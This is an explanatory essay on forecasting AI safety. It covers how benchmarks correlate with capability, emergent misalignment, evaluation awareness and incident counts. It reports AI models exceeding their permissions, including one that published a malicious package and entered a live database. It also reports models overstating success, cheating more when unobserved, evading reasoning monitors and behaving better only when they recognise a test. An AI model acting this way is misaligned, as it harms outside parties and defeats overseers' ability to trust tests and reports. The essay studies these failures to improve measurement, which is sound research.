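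A safety score's high correlation with capability can help forecasters. If truthfulness scores rise because models know more, and models will keep learning more, forecasters have a reason to expect the scores to keep rising. But that rise is not evidence of progress on sycophancy or hazardous knowledge, where more capable models did worse.

But a correlation across models doesn't show that capability caused the safety scores. In a reply to the summary, the LessWrong user shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. The correlation may therefore reflect what developers did in the past. If they start removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive. adamk accepted that the correlations might not persist in more capable models or under new safety techniques. According to the summary, TruthfulQA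 had tracked capability less closely among weaker models.

Harm can also increase while the failure rate falls. A model that acts harmfully in 1% of 1,000 tasks does so ten times. If its successor acts harmfully in only 0.2% of tasks but people trust it with 20,000, it does so 40 times, and some of those actions may be more serious.

Later studies confirm that safety benchmarks differ greatly in how they correlate with capability, and the size and direction of the correlation also depend on which models are tested. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a popular ranking of chat models and its own safety score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' knowledge with how reliably they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 among 21 models, 0.07 among 19 others, and −0.16 among all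 40. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, but the first group alone would have been a poor basis for predicting that more knowledgeable models will misbehave more.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis with 53 models and found broadly the same patterns in models released before and after October 2024. BBQ is one benchmark that follows capability, and developers often use it as their only published test of bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

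### Adding different failures together

Companies and researchers often want a single safety score. For example, the dashboard described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of high-risk behaviour into a Risk Index. Such an average is easiest to project if the tests measure one underlying trait, as the benchmarks in a capability index at least roughly do.

Scores on different safety tests mostly don't rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues found weak and sometimes negative correlations between benchmarks of the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias. A benchmark's scoring method was a better predictor than its subject of which other benchmarks it would resemble. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data on nine benchmarks that did not track capability. Three jailbreak tests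 were more strongly correlated with one another, but many of the other benchmarks barely correlated.

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. In R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang, Han and colleagues audited, a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right in a share π of its answers, so

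F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With π = 0.527, this is 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models scored.

AgentHarm, another of the audited tests, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. If a more capable successor tries just as often and succeeds, it gets a lower safety score, though it is no more willing to do harm.

Small samples can also make such tests look correlated. Among the first seven models in the audit, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven models had a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5.

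### Training on one fault and getting others

Correlations between failures across finished models can't show whether "misaligned" names a natural kind, because developers may have corrected some failures and left others. Training experiments are better evidence, since researchers can introduce one fault and see what else changes.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that such a fault can spread. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers and asked each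 copy 44 unrelated or loosely related questions. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank as a quick way to make money.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the small open model OLMo 3 7B originally gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. After training on bad advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

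Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also found a possible common cause. They used a *sparse autoencoder* to break the network's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed the bad behaviour. In a model trained on insecure code, 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to remove the misalignment.

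This fits Boyd's account of a natural kind, in which several properties occur together because of a shared mechanism. The evidence is also causal, unlike the correlations between benchmarks. Forecasters could then reasonably treat one discovered fault as a warning about others.

However, the fault does not always spread so widely. When OpenAI's researchers trained models that exploited flaws in how real coding tasks were graded, the models deceived and sabotaged oversight more often but did not become broadly misaligned. Training on flawed answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The strongest results therefore come from artificial data made up of thousands of wrong answers that another AI wrote in a similar way.

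The choice of questions affects the measured spread of misalignment. Ten of the 44 questions concern health, so a model trained on bad health advice could fail them without generalising far. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) avoids this problem by counting a bad answer as emergent misalignment only if it falls outside the subject the model was trained on.

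In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar misalignment rates could behave very differently. If one model gives dangerous medical advice in 20% of answers and another praises dictators in 20%, they get the same score, but a hospital would not consider them equally risky.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. The quick recovery from it largely disappeared when they controlled for answer length. This weakens the idea that emergent misalignment works like a single switch that a little good training can turn off.

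A less dramatic explanation is that bad behaviour spreads as the effects of any other training do, to questions that the model already treats as similar. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for studying it this way instead of attributing it to a malicious character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used the original model's internal activity, before any narrow training, to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. If this explanation is right, similarity between situations predicts where a fault will appear better than the word "misaligned" does.

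### Improvements that did not move together

Alignment scores can diverge, as they did for OpenAI's 2026 models. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions, and more responsible in browsing and workplace tasks. But tests in which researchers told it to evade monitoring indicated that it could avoid detection by monitors that read its written reasoning.

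OpenAI also built a new test after the incident involving Hugging Face. It checks whether models go beyond what they are allowed to do when given difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded those limits in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Even zero failures in 100 independent cases would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

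A model that can't complete a task may break the rules trying to finish it, or it may not report that it got stuck. Training that reduces rule-breaking doesn't necessarily make models more likely to report getting stuck.

When one failure becomes rarer and the other more common, the direction of the overall alignment trend can depend on how the two are weighted. For example, if improper actions fall from 10% to 6% while unmentioned obstacles rise from 5% to 8%, the average failure rate falls from 7.5% to 7% with equal weights. If unmentioned obstacles count double, it rises from 6.7% to 7.3%.

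### Ten measured failures and the ones nobody measured

Anthropic (2026) tested whether AI agents could find fixes for alignment failures on their own. The agents worked on ten failures in small models, proposing methods, testing them on a benchmark and using the results to improve the next attempt. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on the same benchmarks. By Anthropic's measure, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap for deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

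The highest benchmark score among many methods tends to exaggerate how well that method works, because some of the score is luck. Anthropic therefore tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in conversations run by Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. This is good evidence that agents can reduce a failure that researchers have already described and measured, at least in models of roughly that size.

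The ten successes are much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has measured. The agents needed a score to improve, and an undiscovered failure doesn't have one. The ten failures also aren't a random sample of everything that can go wrong, because only measurable failures could be included. Researchers could test directly whether the fixes generalise by applying each one and measuring the other nine failures. If a method for reducing deception also reduced sycophancy and the rest, that would support projecting the success to an eleventh failure. If each fix helped only with its own target, the ten successes would be little evidence about the next one.

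Goodhart's law applies to alignment scores too. According to AEI, Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, described Petri as the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on". Once developers use Petri to guide training, its scores are no longer an independent check on their models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce seriously misleading arguments for a model's safety even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Agents with similar training may make the same mistakes, in which case many agreeing studies provide only slightly more evidence than one.

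### What an incident count counts

Incident counts concern real events, so they seem to avoid the problems of artificial tests. The best-known series comes from the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect news reports and combine those about the same event. RockCyber, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023, and 362 for 2025, up 55%.

The number of recorded incidents is roughly

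uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of those events that reach the database.

Growth in any of these raises the count. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, and the database captured the same share of events, a 55% increase in the count would mean harmful events per use had fallen by 22%. If use grew by only 20%, harmful events per use would have risen by 29%. The count could therefore rise whether each use of AI became safer or more dangerous.

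The last factor is not constant. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told TIME that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those. The database can also influence the coverage. According to AI Incident Database (2026), The Guardian covered its analysis of deepfake fraud. Such articles may lead reporters to look for more cases.

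The editors' own research also changes the incident counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 additions to the database for May to July 2026. Reports about an election in Kosovo had prompted Atherton to search the country's local press for earlier cases, and 15 of the additions concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 entries on political influence. Atherton warns that such clusters do not show how often harm occurred in a place or period.

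Most of the additions were not new events either. Of the first 122 on the list, only 41 are dated within those three months. At least 37 are from 2025, and one is from 2020. If analysts count incidents by the year they happened, these 37 alone would raise the 2025 total by about a tenth. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* likewise cautions that figures for past years keep changing. A forecaster who compares a recent year with an older one may therefore be using a less complete count for the recent year.

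A law requiring companies to disclose incidents would cause another break in the incident counts. Suppose journalists find 100 of 1,000 harmful events each year, and the new law makes companies report 300 more. The count would quadruple while the number of events stayed the same. The increase would not be evidence that AI had become more dangerous, though later years under the same law would be easier to compare.

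Counting only serious incidents reduces the influence of minor stories but requires a stable definition of "serious", and Our World in Data notes that there was no agreed standard in 2024. MIT uses a language model to classify the severity of incidents in the database, and reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Applying the same classifier to every year would keep the definition constant, but the count would still miss events that nobody reported.

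Even a complete count of incidents would not measure how well models are aligned. Of the 148 additions, 64 concern scams, political influence or sexual abuse, in which the AI system often does what its user asks. Robotaxi crashes and invented legal citations have other causes. Crashes per kilometre, counted under a fixed reporting rule, would be far more useful for forecasting robotaxi safety than a total that also includes fake videos of politicians.

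### Resistance to attacks nobody has tried

Developers also report how often their models refuse harmful requests when someone tries to get around the safeguards. This rate covers only the attacks tested. When Wang, Han and colleagues used one published attack, 11 of 22 models refused every request. No model had a perfect score when results were averaged over three attacks.

Adding attacks can also make a model look safer. Suppose it refuses all requests under one attack, 90% under a second and 50% under a third, for an average of 80%. If the tester adds two more attacks that never work, the average rises to 88%, but an attacker can still use the third and succeed half the time. An attacker who can switch between methods may do even better, because different attacks may succeed on different requests.

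A refusal rate can also rise because a model refuses too much. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A chart of refusals therefore needs a second line showing how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Resistance to a fixed list of attacks may keep improving as developers train against the list. If testers replace old attacks whenever models learn to resist them, changes in the score on the current list reflect changes in the list as well as in the models, as with scores on the current version of ARC-AGI. Forecasting how well a model will resist future attackers requires testing it with attacks that people devised after it was finished and that its developer had not seen. Such tests can reveal weaknesses but can't rule them out, because a failed attack may have missed one.

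## Good behaviour under test and evaluation awareness

A model that withstands every attack in a test may still behave differently when nobody is testing it. Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests and recognises all of them as tests. The results equally support the claim that the model behaves well in general and the claim that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. These claims differ only in how they predict the model will behave in real use.

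### Where the parallel with grue holds

"Behaves well when it recognises a test" is like Goodman's "grue" because both refer to the conditions of observation. People examined all the emeralds in his example before 2030, and the model recognised all its tests.

Goodman's own solution doesn't help here, since "behaves well when watched" is a well-entrenched predicate. He could dismiss grue because hardly anyone had used it in predictions, but people have long predicted that drivers will slow down near speed cameras and that restaurants will clean their kitchens before an inspection.

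The parallel fails because emeralds do not respond to observers. A model processes text that may contain signs of a test, and its training may have rewarded good behaviour mainly when such signs were present. This possible mechanism makes the worrying claim much more credible than "all emeralds are grue". Researchers can also investigate it by disguising a test, altering the model's internal signs of recognising one, or reading records of real use.

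A harder case comes from Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, who discuss a model that misbehaves only when it is sure that it is in real use. The table compares it with the other two:

| Situation | Always behaves well | Behaves well only when it recognises a test | Misbehaves only when sure it is in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test it recognises | Well | Well | Well |
| Test it is unsure about | Well | Badly | Well |
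| Test it is sure is real use | Well | Badly | Badly |
| Real use it takes for a test | Well | Well | Well |

A test can expose the model in the third column by leaving it unsure whether it is being tested, but can expose the model in the fourth column only by completely convincing it that it isn't.

### How well models recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In each of six groups of tests, the model classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It also classified 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it misclassified,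 users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 26.8% of tests for scheming, 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks, and none of the capability tests.

People and models seem to notice similar signs that a scenario is a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Needham and colleagues that found a strong correlation between models' and people's judgments of whether a scenario was authentic. Signs of a test included specialist vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversation. The correlation doesn't show whether models or people are more often right. Human reviewers could still help testers remove the obvious signs, though models may detect some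 that people miss.

In a November 2026 study summarised on METR's *Notes* page, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a *honeypot*, a situation designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. A model that behaves well only when it recognises an alignment test could therefore misbehave in capability tests, where researchers can observe it.

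Evaluation awareness can distort capability scores too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

### Whether awareness grows with model size

If larger models recognise tests more often, developers might be able to forecast when their tests will stop working. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims that awareness follows a power law in model size, based on 15 models from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of a model, the researchers built a *probe*, which scores how closely the model's internal activity resembles its typical activity on test prompts. They measured the probe's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random test prompt higher than a random real one, which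 would be 0.5 if it were guessing.

Several choices could have helped produce the trend. The researchers plotted how far the AUROC was from 0.5, so a probe that got most pairs the wrong way round still counted as a sign of awareness. For the trend, they used only each model's best layer, and larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to score high by luck. They also left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing unusual results and possible contamination. In the appendix, awareness in those models did not rise with size.

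*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) retested the trend on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen. The earlier study used Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 2, so the trend may still hold in some families, but it can't be extrapolated to all of them.

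The evidence that evaluation awareness is rising is better for successive frontier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's automated audits, a judge using interpretability tools found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were 32%, 35% and 36%. However, this measure combines recognising a test with acting on it, and cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

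Training to improve capabilities may also increase evaluation awareness. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI tracked this awareness in its o3 model during a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment exercises. The share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about how a task is graded can help a model earn reward, so awareness may keep rising as developers expand this kind of training.

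Whether there is a trend also depends on how awareness is measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with what six open models wrote. Across 1,000 prompts, the correlation was never stronger than 0.19, and for most models it was no better than with a random probe. In the larger of two Olmo models, the probe's accuracy had roughly levelled off before the final training stage, but the share of answers showing any sign of awareness then rose from 3.8% to 6.1%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that counting written signs of awareness gives only a lower limit on awareness itself.

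### The argument that better scores are worthless

O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy report, warns that some models can present themselves in tests as safer than they are. A stronger version of this worry holds that once awareness rises, a falling rate of bad behaviour is worthless as evidence. That conclusion requires four premises:

1. Newer models recognise a larger share of tests.
2. Recognising a test makes a model behave better.
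3. Models in real use rarely think that they are in a test.
4. No other evidence can separate better conduct from better recognition.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, misbehaves at rate *r* in those, and misbehaves at rate *u* in the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is

a × r + (1 − a) × u.

If the model treats real use like a test it doesn't recognise, its rate there is *u*. In this invented example, two explanations give the same improvement:

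| Model | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour when recognised | Misbehaviour otherwise | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 2% | 20% | 14.6% |
| New model, better only at recognising tests | 80% | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |
| New model, better behaved | 80% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Real-world misbehaviour stays at 20% under one explanation and falls to 5.6% under the other. The premise that newer models recognise more tests is plausible for frontier models, given the system cards. But if recognising a test doesn't change how a model behaves, as in the last row, its score is still informative even if it recognises every test.

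### Does recognising a test change conduct?

Models sometimes behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about the results, reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, as we would expect if awareness had been improving its behaviour. But the suppressed features may also have other effects, such as making the model wary of suspicious requests in general.

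Other models responded differently. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in an open Nemotron model barely changed its self-preservation score, while inducing awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Only 0.8% of the model's responses had contained words indicating awareness, so there was probably little to suppress. A digest of Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, also called *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that suppression made the model more willing to help people misuse it but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did normally. This is evidence that its improvement over them was at least partly real, unless the suppression was incomplete.

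Prompts are a simpler way to change what a model knows about its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across a set of honeypots, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. We would expect this pattern if a model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test of its behaviour. The results come from a few days' work that peralice calls very tentative, and the added line was tried in only one environment.

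That line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured, and the two can have different effects. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false objective changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

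In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found a similar split in an open Qwen model given potentially dangerous requests. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. When the researchers inserted such statements into the model's reasoning, 10 of 11 insertions changed compliance in the predicted direction. A single figure for evaluation awareness can therefore combine statements that make a model safer with statements that make it more dangerous.

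Tests can make models look worse than they are. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. In one of OpenAI's tests of o3, reasoning about oversight and reward increased greatly during training, with no significant net change in misconduct. Recognising a test therefore improves conduct for some models in some tests, but not as a general rule.

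Even a few unrecognised tests can be informative, so the last premise, that no other evidence can help, is too strong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tests go unrecognised, and a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test but has a 10% chance of misbehaving in each test it doesn't recognise. Its chance of a clean record is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A model that always behaves well is certain to have a clean record, so such a record favours good behaviour by about 190 to 1, even if the testers don't know which 50 tests went unrecognised. But if the chance of misbehaving in each unrecognised test is 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.05 to 1.

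When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.99% of the tests for scheming. If models recognise tests that reliably while taking them, only about one of these tests in 10,000 would be informative, and the argument is nearly right, but only about these tests.

### Taking the real world for a test

The premise that models in real use rarely think they are in a test seems to hold for ordinary chat, but it failed in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude models taking part in hacking exercises had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database.

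Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. To see whether it could have recognised that they were real, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the context. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the evidence was real.

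Anthropic first attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated, but now thinks that claim was too strong. It reran Mythos 5 from just before the decision to upload the package, with added signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of runs either way. When told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route. A mistaken belief can't fully explain the attacks, because the added signs weakened that belief but barely changed how often the model went ahead. Anthropic attributes the attacks to both biased reasoning and recklessness.

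Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet and stopped when it realised that it wasn't, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.

These incidents don't fit any column of the table of hypotheses, because every hypothesis predicts good behaviour when a model mistakes real use for a test. In a hacking exercise, the model is supposed to break into the target, which is harmful if the target is real. A safety forecast therefore has to account for models that mistake real use for a test as well as models that recognise tests.

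Anthropic's attempt to recreate the Mythos 5 incident shows how hard it is to measure improvements in behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of simulated runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% doesn't show how often they would attack a real system.

### Evidence from real use

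The most direct way to make a test realistic is to build it from real conversations. In a method they call *deployment simulation*, Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones.

The method also makes forecasts that developers can check after release. For types of prohibited content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, it predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was no better on average than assuming no change since the previous model. Its largest error was for a form of cheating in which the model used its browser as a calculator while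 acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. For coding agents, the simulation must also imitate files and network services. OpenAI's simulator, given access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, produced work that another model could barely distinguish from real work.

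Records of real use avoid the problem of imitating it, but they are available only after people have started using a model. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2%, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in another 2% or so. To learn whether awareness of being tested had improved a model's test scores, an analyst would need to compare such rates with test results for the same model and the same misbehaviour.

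### Changing what models know or suspect

Measurements of a model's internal activity can help where data from real use are missing, if researchers know how well the measurements work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers built to produce a marker when it classifies its situation as a test, so that they can try out methods on a known case. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker's frequency to almost zero. Stating that the model was deployed reduced it much less, perhaps because developers can also evaluate deployed models. Altering the model's internal activity was less effective than using the prompt to suggest or deny an evaluation. If such an alteration leaves another model's behaviour unchanged, it may therefore have failed to remove that model's awareness of being evaluated.

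Developers could instead try to stop models from learning about tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing details of particular tests and oversight methods from pretraining data. Cam acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Filtering the data would also leave cues in the test itself, such as a fake-looking environment.

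Training models not to mention tests is riskier. Between o3's capabilities training and its release, the share of samples in one test where it reasoned about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had begun to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use look more like a test, rather than making tests more realistic. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure that nobody is testing it would then have fewer opportunities to do so. But the Anthropic incidents raise a serious objection. Mythos 5 dismissed signs that it was harming real systems on the grounds that it might be in a simulation, and encouraging that doubt could make such a model more dangerous.

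### What to report with the score

A chart of falling misbehaviour should show the share of tests that each model recognised as tests. The developer should use the same detection method for every model and also apply it to a sample of real use. It should report internal signs of recognition separately from what the model writes. Otherwise, a model that stops mentioning tests will look as if it no longer notices them.

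The chart should also show how awareness affects behaviour. cheema uses the term *evaluation invariance* for the extent to which a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Developers could estimate this by running the same tasks with awareness raised and lowered, and reporting the direction and size of the change. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests it recognises and tests it doesn't takes less work but is less reliable, because the most recognisable tests may also contain the most obvious temptations.

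Developers should publish a forecast of how often each misbehaviour will occur in real use, and later publish the observed rate. If a model can act on outside systems, they should also test how often it mistakes real surroundings for simulated ones, and whether it stops when the evidence is mixed. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, so its earlier scores did not predict what Mythos 5 would do in one.
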